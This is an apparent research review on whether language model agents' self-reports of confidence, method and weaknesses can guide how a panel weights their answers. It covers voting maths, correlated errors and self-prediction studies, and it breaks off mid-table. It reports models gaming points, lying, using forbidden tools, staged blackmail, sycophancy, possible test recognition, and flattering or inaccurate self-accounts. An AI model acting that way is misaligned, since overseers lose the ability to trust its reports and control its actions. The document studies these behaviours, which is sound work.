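# Whether language model agents' self-reported methods and blind spots are accurate enough to guide how their outputs are weighted

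## What agents say about themselves, and what a weight requires

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task, often in several steps and with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers sometimes put the same question to several agents and combine the answers, because one agent may be right where another fails. The simplest way to combine them is to count each answer once. If some agents are more reliable, their answers should count for more, and the developer has to find out which agents those are. Past records or patterns in the answers can show this, but both take many questions to build up. An agent's self-report, which is anything it says about its own confidence, method, tendencies or limits, is quicker to obtain.

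In a hypothetical example, a company asks a panel of three agents whether a change to its payment software opens a security hole, and also asks each agent about itself.

| Agent | Answer | Stated confidence | Reported method | Reported weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.80 | Traced how user input reaches the database | May miss flaws that depend on timing |
| B | No | 0.99 | Compared the change with known attacks | Rare programming languages |
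| C | No | 0.80 | Read the changed files line by line | Loses details in very long files |

By a simple count, the answer is no. Whether the company should override that answer depends on how much weight the last three columns deserve, and those columns contain different kinds of claims.

Stated confidence is an agent's estimate of the probability that a given answer is right. Anyone with an answer key can check these estimates over many questions. The method column is a claim about what produced the answer. To check it, a researcher has to change something in the input and see whether the answer changes as the account implies. If it does, the account reflects what determined the answer, and researchers call it a faithful explanation. The weaknesses, like the contents of an agent card (a published description of what an agent can do), are standing claims about whole classes of task, and error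 rates on each class can confirm or refute them. A blind spot, as used here, is a kind of task or error on which an agent fails without signalling that it may fail, so blind spots are missing from the last column.

Only the reported confidence is a number. To assign a weight based on B's method, someone must judge how well comparison with known attacks works on this sort of change and trust that B did what it reported. The company can use a list of weaknesses to decide when to lower a weight, but not by how much.

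*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts existing methods of scoring confidence into three families. Some use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, some measure agreement among repeated answers, and some ask the model to state a number. Only the scores from the third family are self-reports.

### Measuring stated confidence

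Suppose agent A has a record of ten earlier answers. It stated 0.9 confidence on five of them and got four right. It stated 0.6 confidence on the other five and got two right.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A is overconfident at both levels, because 80% of its answers at 0.9 confidence were correct, and 40% of those at 0.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps across confidence bins, weighted by bin size. The two bins here are the same size, so the ECE is the mean of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15.

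Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. A's six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the failure has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

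The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Lower scores are better. A's average is 0.225, and an agent that always states 0.5 gets 0.25.

These measures can give very different results. Another agent, for example, also got six of its ten answers right, but stated 0.6 for every answer.

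| Record of ten answers, six correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stating 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| A, with 0.9 corrected to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| An agent that always states 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. The middle row shows recalibration, which uses an agent's past record to correct its stated confidence. This corrects the overall level of confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

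Confidence that varies from question to question provides information that average accuracy does not. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for a predictor that is right 70% of the time on two-option questions. If its confidence is always 0.7, each response carries 0.12 bits of information about the truth. If its confidence is 0.6 on two thirds of the questions and 0.9 on the rest, and both figures are accurate, each response carries 0.20 bits on average. A predictor that either knows the answer or knows that it is guessing reaches 0.40 bits at the same overall accuracy. A group's best possible accuracy also rises with its members' ability to distinguish questions they are likely to get right from those they are less sure of. This is the strongest theoretical reason to ask agents about their confidence, because a fixed weight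 based on track record treats all three predictors alike.

### From votes to weights

A majority vote chooses the answer given by the most agents, which may be less than half of them when there are more than two options. Its classical justification is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Karge (2026) explains in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, the theorem assumes two options and voters who are equally competent, better than chance and independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three agents and 73% with nine.

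When competence differs, a weighted vote can do better. It chooses the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight, and for independent agents the right weights follow from elementary probability. Take two options, yes and no, equally likely at the outset, and an agent that is right with probability p. If it votes yes, that vote was p/(1 − p) times as likely to occur in a world where yes is true as in one where no is true. For an agent with p = 0.9 the ratio is 9. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the odds in favour of yes after all the votes are

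odds of yes = (product of p/(1 − p) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over the no voters).

Yes is the better answer when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition becomes a comparison of two totals in which each agent contributes

weight = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The log-odds weight for an agent that is right with probability p is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 1.39 at 0.8, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. The weight is negative below 0.5, because a vote from an agent that is usually wrong is evidence for the other option.

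Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that no other rule is more accurate than this one when votes are independent. An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so adding or removing other agents doesn't change it. Shapley and Grofman also gave an example in which weak members help strong ones. In a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a single strong member is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%. Weighting the votes by this rule raises accuracy to 92.7%, because the two strong members decide the outcome when they agree, and a majority of the three weak members decides it when the strong two disagree.

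For a question with K options, an agent's errors spread over K − 1 wrong answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, shuffle the option labels at random, which makes each wrong label equally likely, with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Dividing p by that figure and taking the logarithm gives

weight = ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)).

They prove that this weight is optimal for independent agents, and that majority voting is optimal when all the agents are equally accurate. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more options, because agents that err independently are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, two agreeing agents with accuracy 0.6 have less combined weight than one agent with accuracy 0.9. The weights are equal at five options, and the pair has more weight at six or more.

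The derivation does not require p to be a long-run average. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) replaces p with a person's stated confidence in the current answer, which is legitimate if that confidence is accurate. In the study, 21 students in groups of three judged from a rapid run of coloured disks whether a coin was fair, a task on which people's confidence is known to be well calibrated. Confidence-weighted voting matched the accuracy of the groups' real discussions, while unweighted voting was less accurate. Self-reports can therefore work as weights, at least for people on a task chosen for good calibration.

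### Good and bad weights for the same panel

If A is right on 90% of two-option questions like the security question, and B and C are each right on 60%, independently, the correct weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. A outweighs B and C combined, so the panel always follows A and is right 90% of the time. With the votes in the table, the odds of yes are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so yes is 80% likely even though two of the three agents said no.

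A majority vote is right when all three agents are right (0.324), when A and exactly one other are right (0.432), or when B and C are right and A is wrong (0.036). These add up to 79.2%, so weighting the agents equally makes the panel almost eleven points less accurate than A alone.

Suppose the company instead uses the agents' stated confidences, which are 0.80 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.80 for C on every question. The log-odds weights become 1.39, 4.60 and 1.39. B outweighs the others combined, so the panel follows B and is right 60% of the time. For the votes in the table, the formula now gives "no" a 99% probability, when its true probability is 20%.

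| Weights | What decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of true accuracy | Agent A | 90% |
| Equal | Any two that agree | 79.2% |
| Log-odds of stated confidence | Agent B | 60% |
| Stated confidence, used directly | Any two that agree | 79.2% |

The last row is equivalent to a majority vote. With three agents and two options, any two confidences above one half add up to more than the third, so using raw confidence as a weight can never change the result. The log-odds formula can change it, for better or worse. Under that formula, B alone decides the result once it states a confidence above about 0.94.

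Smaller errors often do no harm. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, point out that a weighted voting rule changes only when the set of winning coalitions changes, and that five voters allow only seven distinct rules. In their example, five experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. An assessor who judges their competence poorly gives them weights that are far too close together, yet the group is still right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under optimal weights and 82% under a simple majority. In their analysis, most of the benefit comes from getting the sign of each weight and the order of the experts right, so B's report does harm because it inverts the order.

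### What a self-report has to supply

The example suggests three requirements for the numbers: they must be comparable between agents, rank the agents correctly on the question at hand, and contain information specific to the agent that gives them.

Comparability is harder to achieve than it looks, because a bias shared by every agent does not cancel out. If A, B and C were all overconfident enough to multiply their true odds of being correct by ten, they would state probabilities of about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.94. The order is still correct, but B and C together now outweigh A, and the panel's accuracy returns to 79.2%. Recalibrating each agent would fix this, but it requires the track record that self-reports were supposed to replace. Karge's own model of voting also relies on past results, since its agents learn their reliability from feedback over many rounds and abstain when it seems too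 low.

Weighting agents by stated confidence depends on whether the more confident agent tends to be right when agents disagree. Researchers normally compute AUROC for one agent over many questions, so it measures how well that agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not how agents rank on the same question. Three agents could each state 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones and score well, but their weights would be equal on every question and the panel would take a majority vote.

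Choosing the right model for each question could raise accuracy considerably. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a hard multiple-choice set where the best model scored 85% and a perfect choice every time would have scored 97%. But choosing well is hard. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four routers, programs that pick a model after reading the question, and none captured more than 9% of the available gain. An agent that has already worked on the question may have information that the question's wording does not contain, so its self-report could help with the choice.

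Since the early work on models' self-knowledge, researchers have been concerned with whether a model's self-reports contain information specific to that model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question before they tried it. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task and carried over partly to new ones, where they were less well calibrated. The researchers noted that a model might simply be learning how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. A general judgement of difficulty is useful for deciding which questions to send to a human, but it gives no reason to prefer one agent to another.

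Those predictions came from an added output layer, and what a model says in words can differ from what it can do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked for a brown, fibrous coal, but denied knowing the answer when the question began with "Do you know the answer?"

The classic warning about self-reported methods comes from research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general theories about what plausibly causes such choices, and are right when the theory happens to fit.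 In another of their experiments, readers of a passage from a novel said that certain lines had heightened its emotional effect. The lines had made no measurable difference, and people who had read the passage without them predicted almost the same effect.

The same comparison with outsiders can be made for agents by putting the question to an agent twice, once about itself and once about capable AI agents in general (the generic-agent question). If the two replies predict the agent's behaviour equally well, the self-report contains no information specific to that agent, even if it sounds sensible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests knowledge of a decision's causes, not introspection on the decision itself. That distinction may matter for theories of mind, but it does little to make self-reports more useful for weighting answers,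 because people doing the weighting read a method report to learn what caused the answer.

### Errors that agents share

All the arithmetic so far assumes that errors are independent, but language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures.

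When agents share errors, log-odds weighting counts the same evidence more than once. If two agents agree at 0.8 each, the formula gives their shared answer a probability of 0.94, but if one agent duplicates the other, the correct probability is still 0.8. Elahi and colleagues found this overconfidence in pairs of debating models and reduced it by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on past data. For a pair, a common discount doesn't change which answer is chosen. In a larger panel, where some agents are more alike than others, the chosen answer can depend on which agents' weights are reduced.

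A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n agents with average correlation r are worth: n/(1 + (n − 1)r). *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. Measured correlations are higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority judgment of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, even with the correct answers available, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and independent panels on any dataset.

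Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the experiment supports this only for weights that stay fixed for each judge. All nine judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 items, so weights that changed from item to item could in principle have reached 94.9%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. No weights, whatever their source, can help on the remaining questions, because, as Chen proves, a panel that must return one of its members' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. In a standard mathematics test, all of 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems.

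Below that ceiling, a self-report would have to give a correct minority enough weight to override a confident majority. Suppose eight agents agree on a two-option question, each with 0.7 confidence, and a ninth dissents. If the formula treats all the agents as independent, the dissenter needs a stated confidence of about 0.999 to outweigh the other eight. If those eight provide only as much evidence as two independent agents, 0.85 is enough.

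## Twelve models predict their own behaviour

A developer who weights agents by what they say about themselves needs each statement to be true of the agent that makes it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models how often they would behave in certain ways and compared the answers with how often they did. They tested nine models from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized, such as Llama 3.3 70B, and three are frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested each frontier model with reasoning off and again with a low level of reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total.

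Nine evaluations measured the models' behaviour. One tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The others tested for giving up a correct answer under pressure, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying when told to, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing a customer over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios.

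### How the test works

The researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. A model answers a question, a simulated user insists that another option is correct, and the researchers record whether the model abandons its answer. Each subject is one condition. If a model gets 15 of 20 anatomy questions right and then gives up 6 of those 15 answers, its measured sycophancy rate for anatomy is 40%.

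The model also predicts its rate for each subject. In the simplest version, it reads a short description of the situation and states how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Predictions that are ten points too low for every subject can still score 1, but a model that predicts the same rate for every subject gets 0.

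Measured rates contain chance error. A rate of 40% based on 15 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the score a perfect predictor could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, the point at which half the variation between conditions is noise.

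For eight of the nine evaluations, the researchers chose the settings for each prediction method on part of the data (for sycophancy, 34 of the 57 subjects). They then wrote down what they expected and scored the remaining conditions once. The ninth evaluation, on blackmail and similar acts, had no tuning data.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its self-report scored zero. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its actual behaviour. The average rate at which the other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.37.

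### What the predictions were worth

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods, which differed in the information available and the subject of the question. The main results below are averaged over models and evaluations.

| Information | Who predicts | About whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model | Itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
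| The model's record on other conditions | The model | Itself | +0.19 |
| The same record | Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model | Itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, averaged | Themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No one | | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the models about themselves did not. When the models saw the exact items, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves. The 95% interval for the difference includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for the answers about themselves.

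A model's own record was also no more useful to that model than to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records and predicted better. It may simply be a better forecaster than some of the models it was compared with, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six smaller models read one another's records. These models scored +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on the others'.

The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several predictions, which cancels out individual errors and gives the group an advantage over any single model. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against each other model's behaviour. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25 respectively, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

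The +0.53 correlation reflects how much behaviour the models have in common. Blandfort and Pawar used this kind of correlation, adjusted for the noise ceiling, to estimate how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation is specific to one model. For accuracy the share was about 4%, because models largely find the same subjects hard, so a model's failure to predict its own accuracy means little. For breaking the airline's policy the share was about 97%, and other models' behaviour did not help predict it (−0.09). Self-predictions based on the items reached only +0.11. However, this evaluation had just seven test conditions, and the models saw only the start of each interaction, so the low score may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange.

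### Why the self-advantage matters for weighting

An agent's report that it is strong in law and weak in chemistry may be accurate, but if it fits most models equally well, it gives no reason to prefer that agent to another. With a self-advantage of 0.02, a developer could swap two agents' self-descriptions and lose almost no predictive accuracy.

To be useful, differences between the models' self-descriptions would have to reflect real differences in behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with the six smaller models. They subtracted each model's answer about AI agents in general from its answer about itself, then compared the result with how far the model's behaviour differed from the other models' average. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

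Of the nine evaluations, accuracy is the most relevant to weighting a model's outputs. Predictions based on the exact questions correlated at +0.43 with the predicting model's own accuracy by subject and at +0.40 with other models' accuracy. In another test, the six smaller models predicted the accuracy of each named model in the group, including themselves, without seeing the questions. Predictions about themselves scored +0.16 on average, and predictions about others scored +0.15. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3's results better than Llama 3.3 did.

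Self-predictions based on the exact items still had a small positive correlation with the model's behaviour after accounting for what other models' behaviour could already predict (+0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20). That is about 1.4% of the remaining variation, and most of it came from the evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy. Some of it may not be self-knowledge, because a model can notice something in an item that affects AI systems generally but that this group's average misses. Self-reports based only on a description added +0.04, which could be chance.

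Blandfort and Pawar also combined the self-predictions with other models' behaviour. On the tuning data, this raised the correlation for demographic bias from 0.49 to 0.53 but lowered it for accuracy from 0.78 to 0.76. A developer who already had other models' results would have gained little from asking a model to predict its own behaviour.

### Flattering answers

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about capable AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower when they had not seen the exact items and 9 points lower when they had. They also predicted higher accuracy for themselves, by 7 points without the items and 2 points with them.

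The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy, and in a follow-up experiment 72% of these answers were exactly zero. When asked about a typical assistant, the same models answered exactly zero 49% of the time and otherwise estimated a frequency. A more explicit question also made the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated, on average, that it would choose wrong answers for points 75% of the time when the description was vague, and 0% of the time once the description spelled out what the test counted.

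Lower answers were sometimes more accurate, though. On that same evaluation, the models' self-reports were on average 2 points below their measured rates, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general question. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because it is less biased on average, but these errors suggest that it is no more precise from case to case. They also added the analysis of flattery after seeing the test results.

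Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, suggest that the flattery may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave 67 models a questionnaire before and after this stage, and descriptions of a warm, absorbed inner life increased in 62 of them. In a separate sample, the models least likely to admit to distress and similar flaws endorsed statements about distress at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at 0.47 when simulating a person. These questions concern feelings and character, so the answers are only indirect evidence about reports on task performance.

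Across the six harmful behaviours, the gap between models' answers about themselves and their answers about AI agents in general ranged from 6 to 32 points. Applying the same correction to every behaviour would therefore not remove the flattery from weights based on these self-reports.

### Larger models and extra training

The frontier models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than the smaller models did. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two groups on four evaluations where both showed enough variation. Frontier self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. When shown the exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but the frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general.

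Reasoning had a similar effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised the score for self-prediction from the items by 0.19 and the score for the general question by 0.28. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 0.06 and 0.26. Reasoning seems to have helped these models work out how AI systems tend to respond to an item, but not to have helped them much in working out how they differ from other systems. More accurate models tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with only twelve entries this could easily be chance.

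Developers might try to teach self-knowledge to models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar measured how strongly four models tended to answer yes on many kinds of question, then fine-tuned each model to state its own rates of saying yes. The correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its actual tendency rose from −0.17 to about 0.72 on kinds of question left out of the training.

But the training also changed the models' behaviour, because the weights that store what a model has learned about itself also produce its behaviour. Llama 3.3's tendency to say yes moved by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for Gemma 4 31B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing how it behaved before the training. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round may shift it further.

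What the models learned also did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. In a second experiment, Llama learned to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Other researchers have interpreted this kind of gain as privileged self-access, but that interpretation is disputed. Llama's self-reports about how it behaves across situations barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19.

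### How far the result reaches

Blandfort and Pawar specified thirteen outcomes in advance. Nine held exactly, one held in part and three failed. One failure strengthens the negative finding. In the tuning data, models had seemed better at predicting their own accuracy and use of forbidden tools, but this advantage disappeared on the held-out conditions.

All nine evaluations are public, so a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which Blandfort and Pawar could not check. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict, so the results are least informative about the best-behaved models. The researchers also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Methods that let a model admit to something indirectly did not generally help, which makes simple concealment less likely.

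These results have two further limits as a guide to weighting outputs. The models predicted rates for whole classes of situation. Judging whether one finished piece of work is right is a different task, because the agent can examine the work. The correlations were also calculated within each model, across situations, so they do not test whether a model that claims more of some quality than other models has more of it.

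### Questionnaires that compare models

Questionnaire studies compare what models say about themselves with how they behave. Earlier ones mostly gave models personality tests designed for people, and the scores predicted little about their behaviour. One explanation was that human traits are the wrong categories for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

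Contreras asked 25 models each question 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. Questions about the same trait gave consistent results (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.93), and the same five traits appeared when Contreras split the data in half.

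To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample, and three language models acting as judges rated all the replies. The people and the judges agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings cannot explain a figure this low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

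The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

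Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words the models wrote (0.12).

The models' self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges and 0.18 with ratings by people. The evidence that these correlations really differ is modest, since it rests on one uncorrected test with a p-value of 0.04. If the difference is real, a developer who checks agents' self-reports against another model's judgement could find them accurate when human raters would not.

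The questions may still have been too far removed from the behaviour. Contreras found that even two styles of question about the same tendencies, direct statements and short scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) brought the questions closer to the behaviour. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires to describe the advice a model gives, then built realistic dilemmas from each statement. Three people checked that every dilemma matched its statement.

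All 25 models in this study rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas on which people were divided. The self-ratings often ranked the models incorrectly on a trait, and weighting their outputs depends on getting that order right.

### When self-reports and behaviour agree

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested eleven models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a moral dilemma in which someone disagrees with the model's answer, factual questions on which the model states its confidence and then revises it, and a test of stereotyped associations. Before each task, the model answered questions about itself.

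Some of these questions came from the Big Five, a standard personality test that asks about broad traits such as agreeableness. Others followed the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that intentions predict actions best when the question names the action and its setting. For the card game, a broad question asks whether the model is cautious, and a specific one asks whether it intends to turn over the cards in this game carefully.

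When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict what people do, but the Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
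|---|---|---|
| Confidence on factual questions | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to disagreement | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' self-reports about giving in to disagreement no longer matched their behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. The models described themselves fairly consistently in the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one had no relation to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behaviour. A model that has just answered questions about independent judgement tends to act accordingly while they are still in the conversation. Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall between self-report and behaviour once the conversations were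 separate.

Self-reports did best on confidence in factual questions, where most of their agreement with behaviour held up under the checks. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this result as provisional because the design did not allow one of their checks on this task. For stereotyped associations, the relationship between self-report and behaviour was also stable, but reversed. The more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were.

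The shared conversation explains much of the gap between this study and the others. Contreras asked every question in a fresh conversation, and Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour separately from the predictions. Specific questions help but are not enough by themselves, because Blandfort and Pawar also named the exact action and still found a correlation of +0.04.

The studies also correlate different things. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the settings, the system prompt and the slant of the questionnaire for one model at a time, and checked whether its answers and its behaviour changed together. A model can do well on this without knowing how it compares with other models. Llama 3.3 70B's answers still agreed with its behaviour across separate conversations in this study, yet its self-reports averaged +0.01 in Blandfort and Pawar's test. Kocielnik and colleagues also didn't include a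 question about AI agents in general, so it is unclear how much of the agreement that remained across separate conversations is specific to each model.

Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' self-reports go along with differences in their behaviour, and suggest that self-reports could help in choosing a model. Two studies of larger groups of models, one by Contreras and one by Taubenfeld and colleagues, mostly did not find this link, so Kocielnik's result is weak support for weighting one agent above another.

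The timing of a self-description therefore matters for a panel of agents. An agent card is written before the task and outside the conversation in which the agent works, and most of the agreement between predicted and actual behaviour disappeared in that setting. A self-description that the agent gives just before it starts may match its behaviour better, but partly because it acts as a mild instruction. A developer who wants that effect can give the instruction directly.

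Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models detailed characters to play. This made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations and often more varied, but it did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any of the models that had lost it. A developer who tells one copy of a model to act as a cautious reviewer and another to act as a bold one may get two distinct self-descriptions without a matching difference in behaviour.

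## Models describe how they reached a decision

A model's explanation of an answer it has just given is a claim that certain considerations produced that answer. This claim is narrower than a prediction of how the model will behave across whole classes of situation. Researchers can check the explanation by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes, or by inferring the considerations from many of the model's choices.

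### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could predict from common sense, then asked the models to state them. The researchers set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos that always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, one for each attribute. An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by its weight, and the character chose the option with the higher score.

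Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and +40 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these features. On a standardised scale, condo A's floor area is 0.5 larger than condo B's and its ceilings are 0.6 higher. A's score minus B's is −80 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.6 = −16, so Macbeth chooses B. Common sense would suggest A, because most buyers like space and high ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights.

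Fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model ends up with the intended weights, so the researchers measured the weights it actually used. Each model made 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the results. In its standard form, this method assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅)),

where d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the two options on the five attributes. It then finds the weights w₁ to w₅ that make the observed choices most likely. If a model keeps picking the condo with lower ceilings when little else differs, the weight for ceiling height comes out negative. The recovered weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had largely worked.

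The researchers then asked each model to imagine choosing for a character and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating the choice. They asked ten times per character and averaged the replies. They collected the reports and the choices in separate conversations, so a model could not infer its preferences by rereading its own decisions.

The original models served as the control. A fine-tuned model might have kept some of its ordinary preferences and reported those correctly from common sense. If so, the original models would also have come close on the same questions, but their reports had almost no relation to the weights the fine-tuned models used.

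| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
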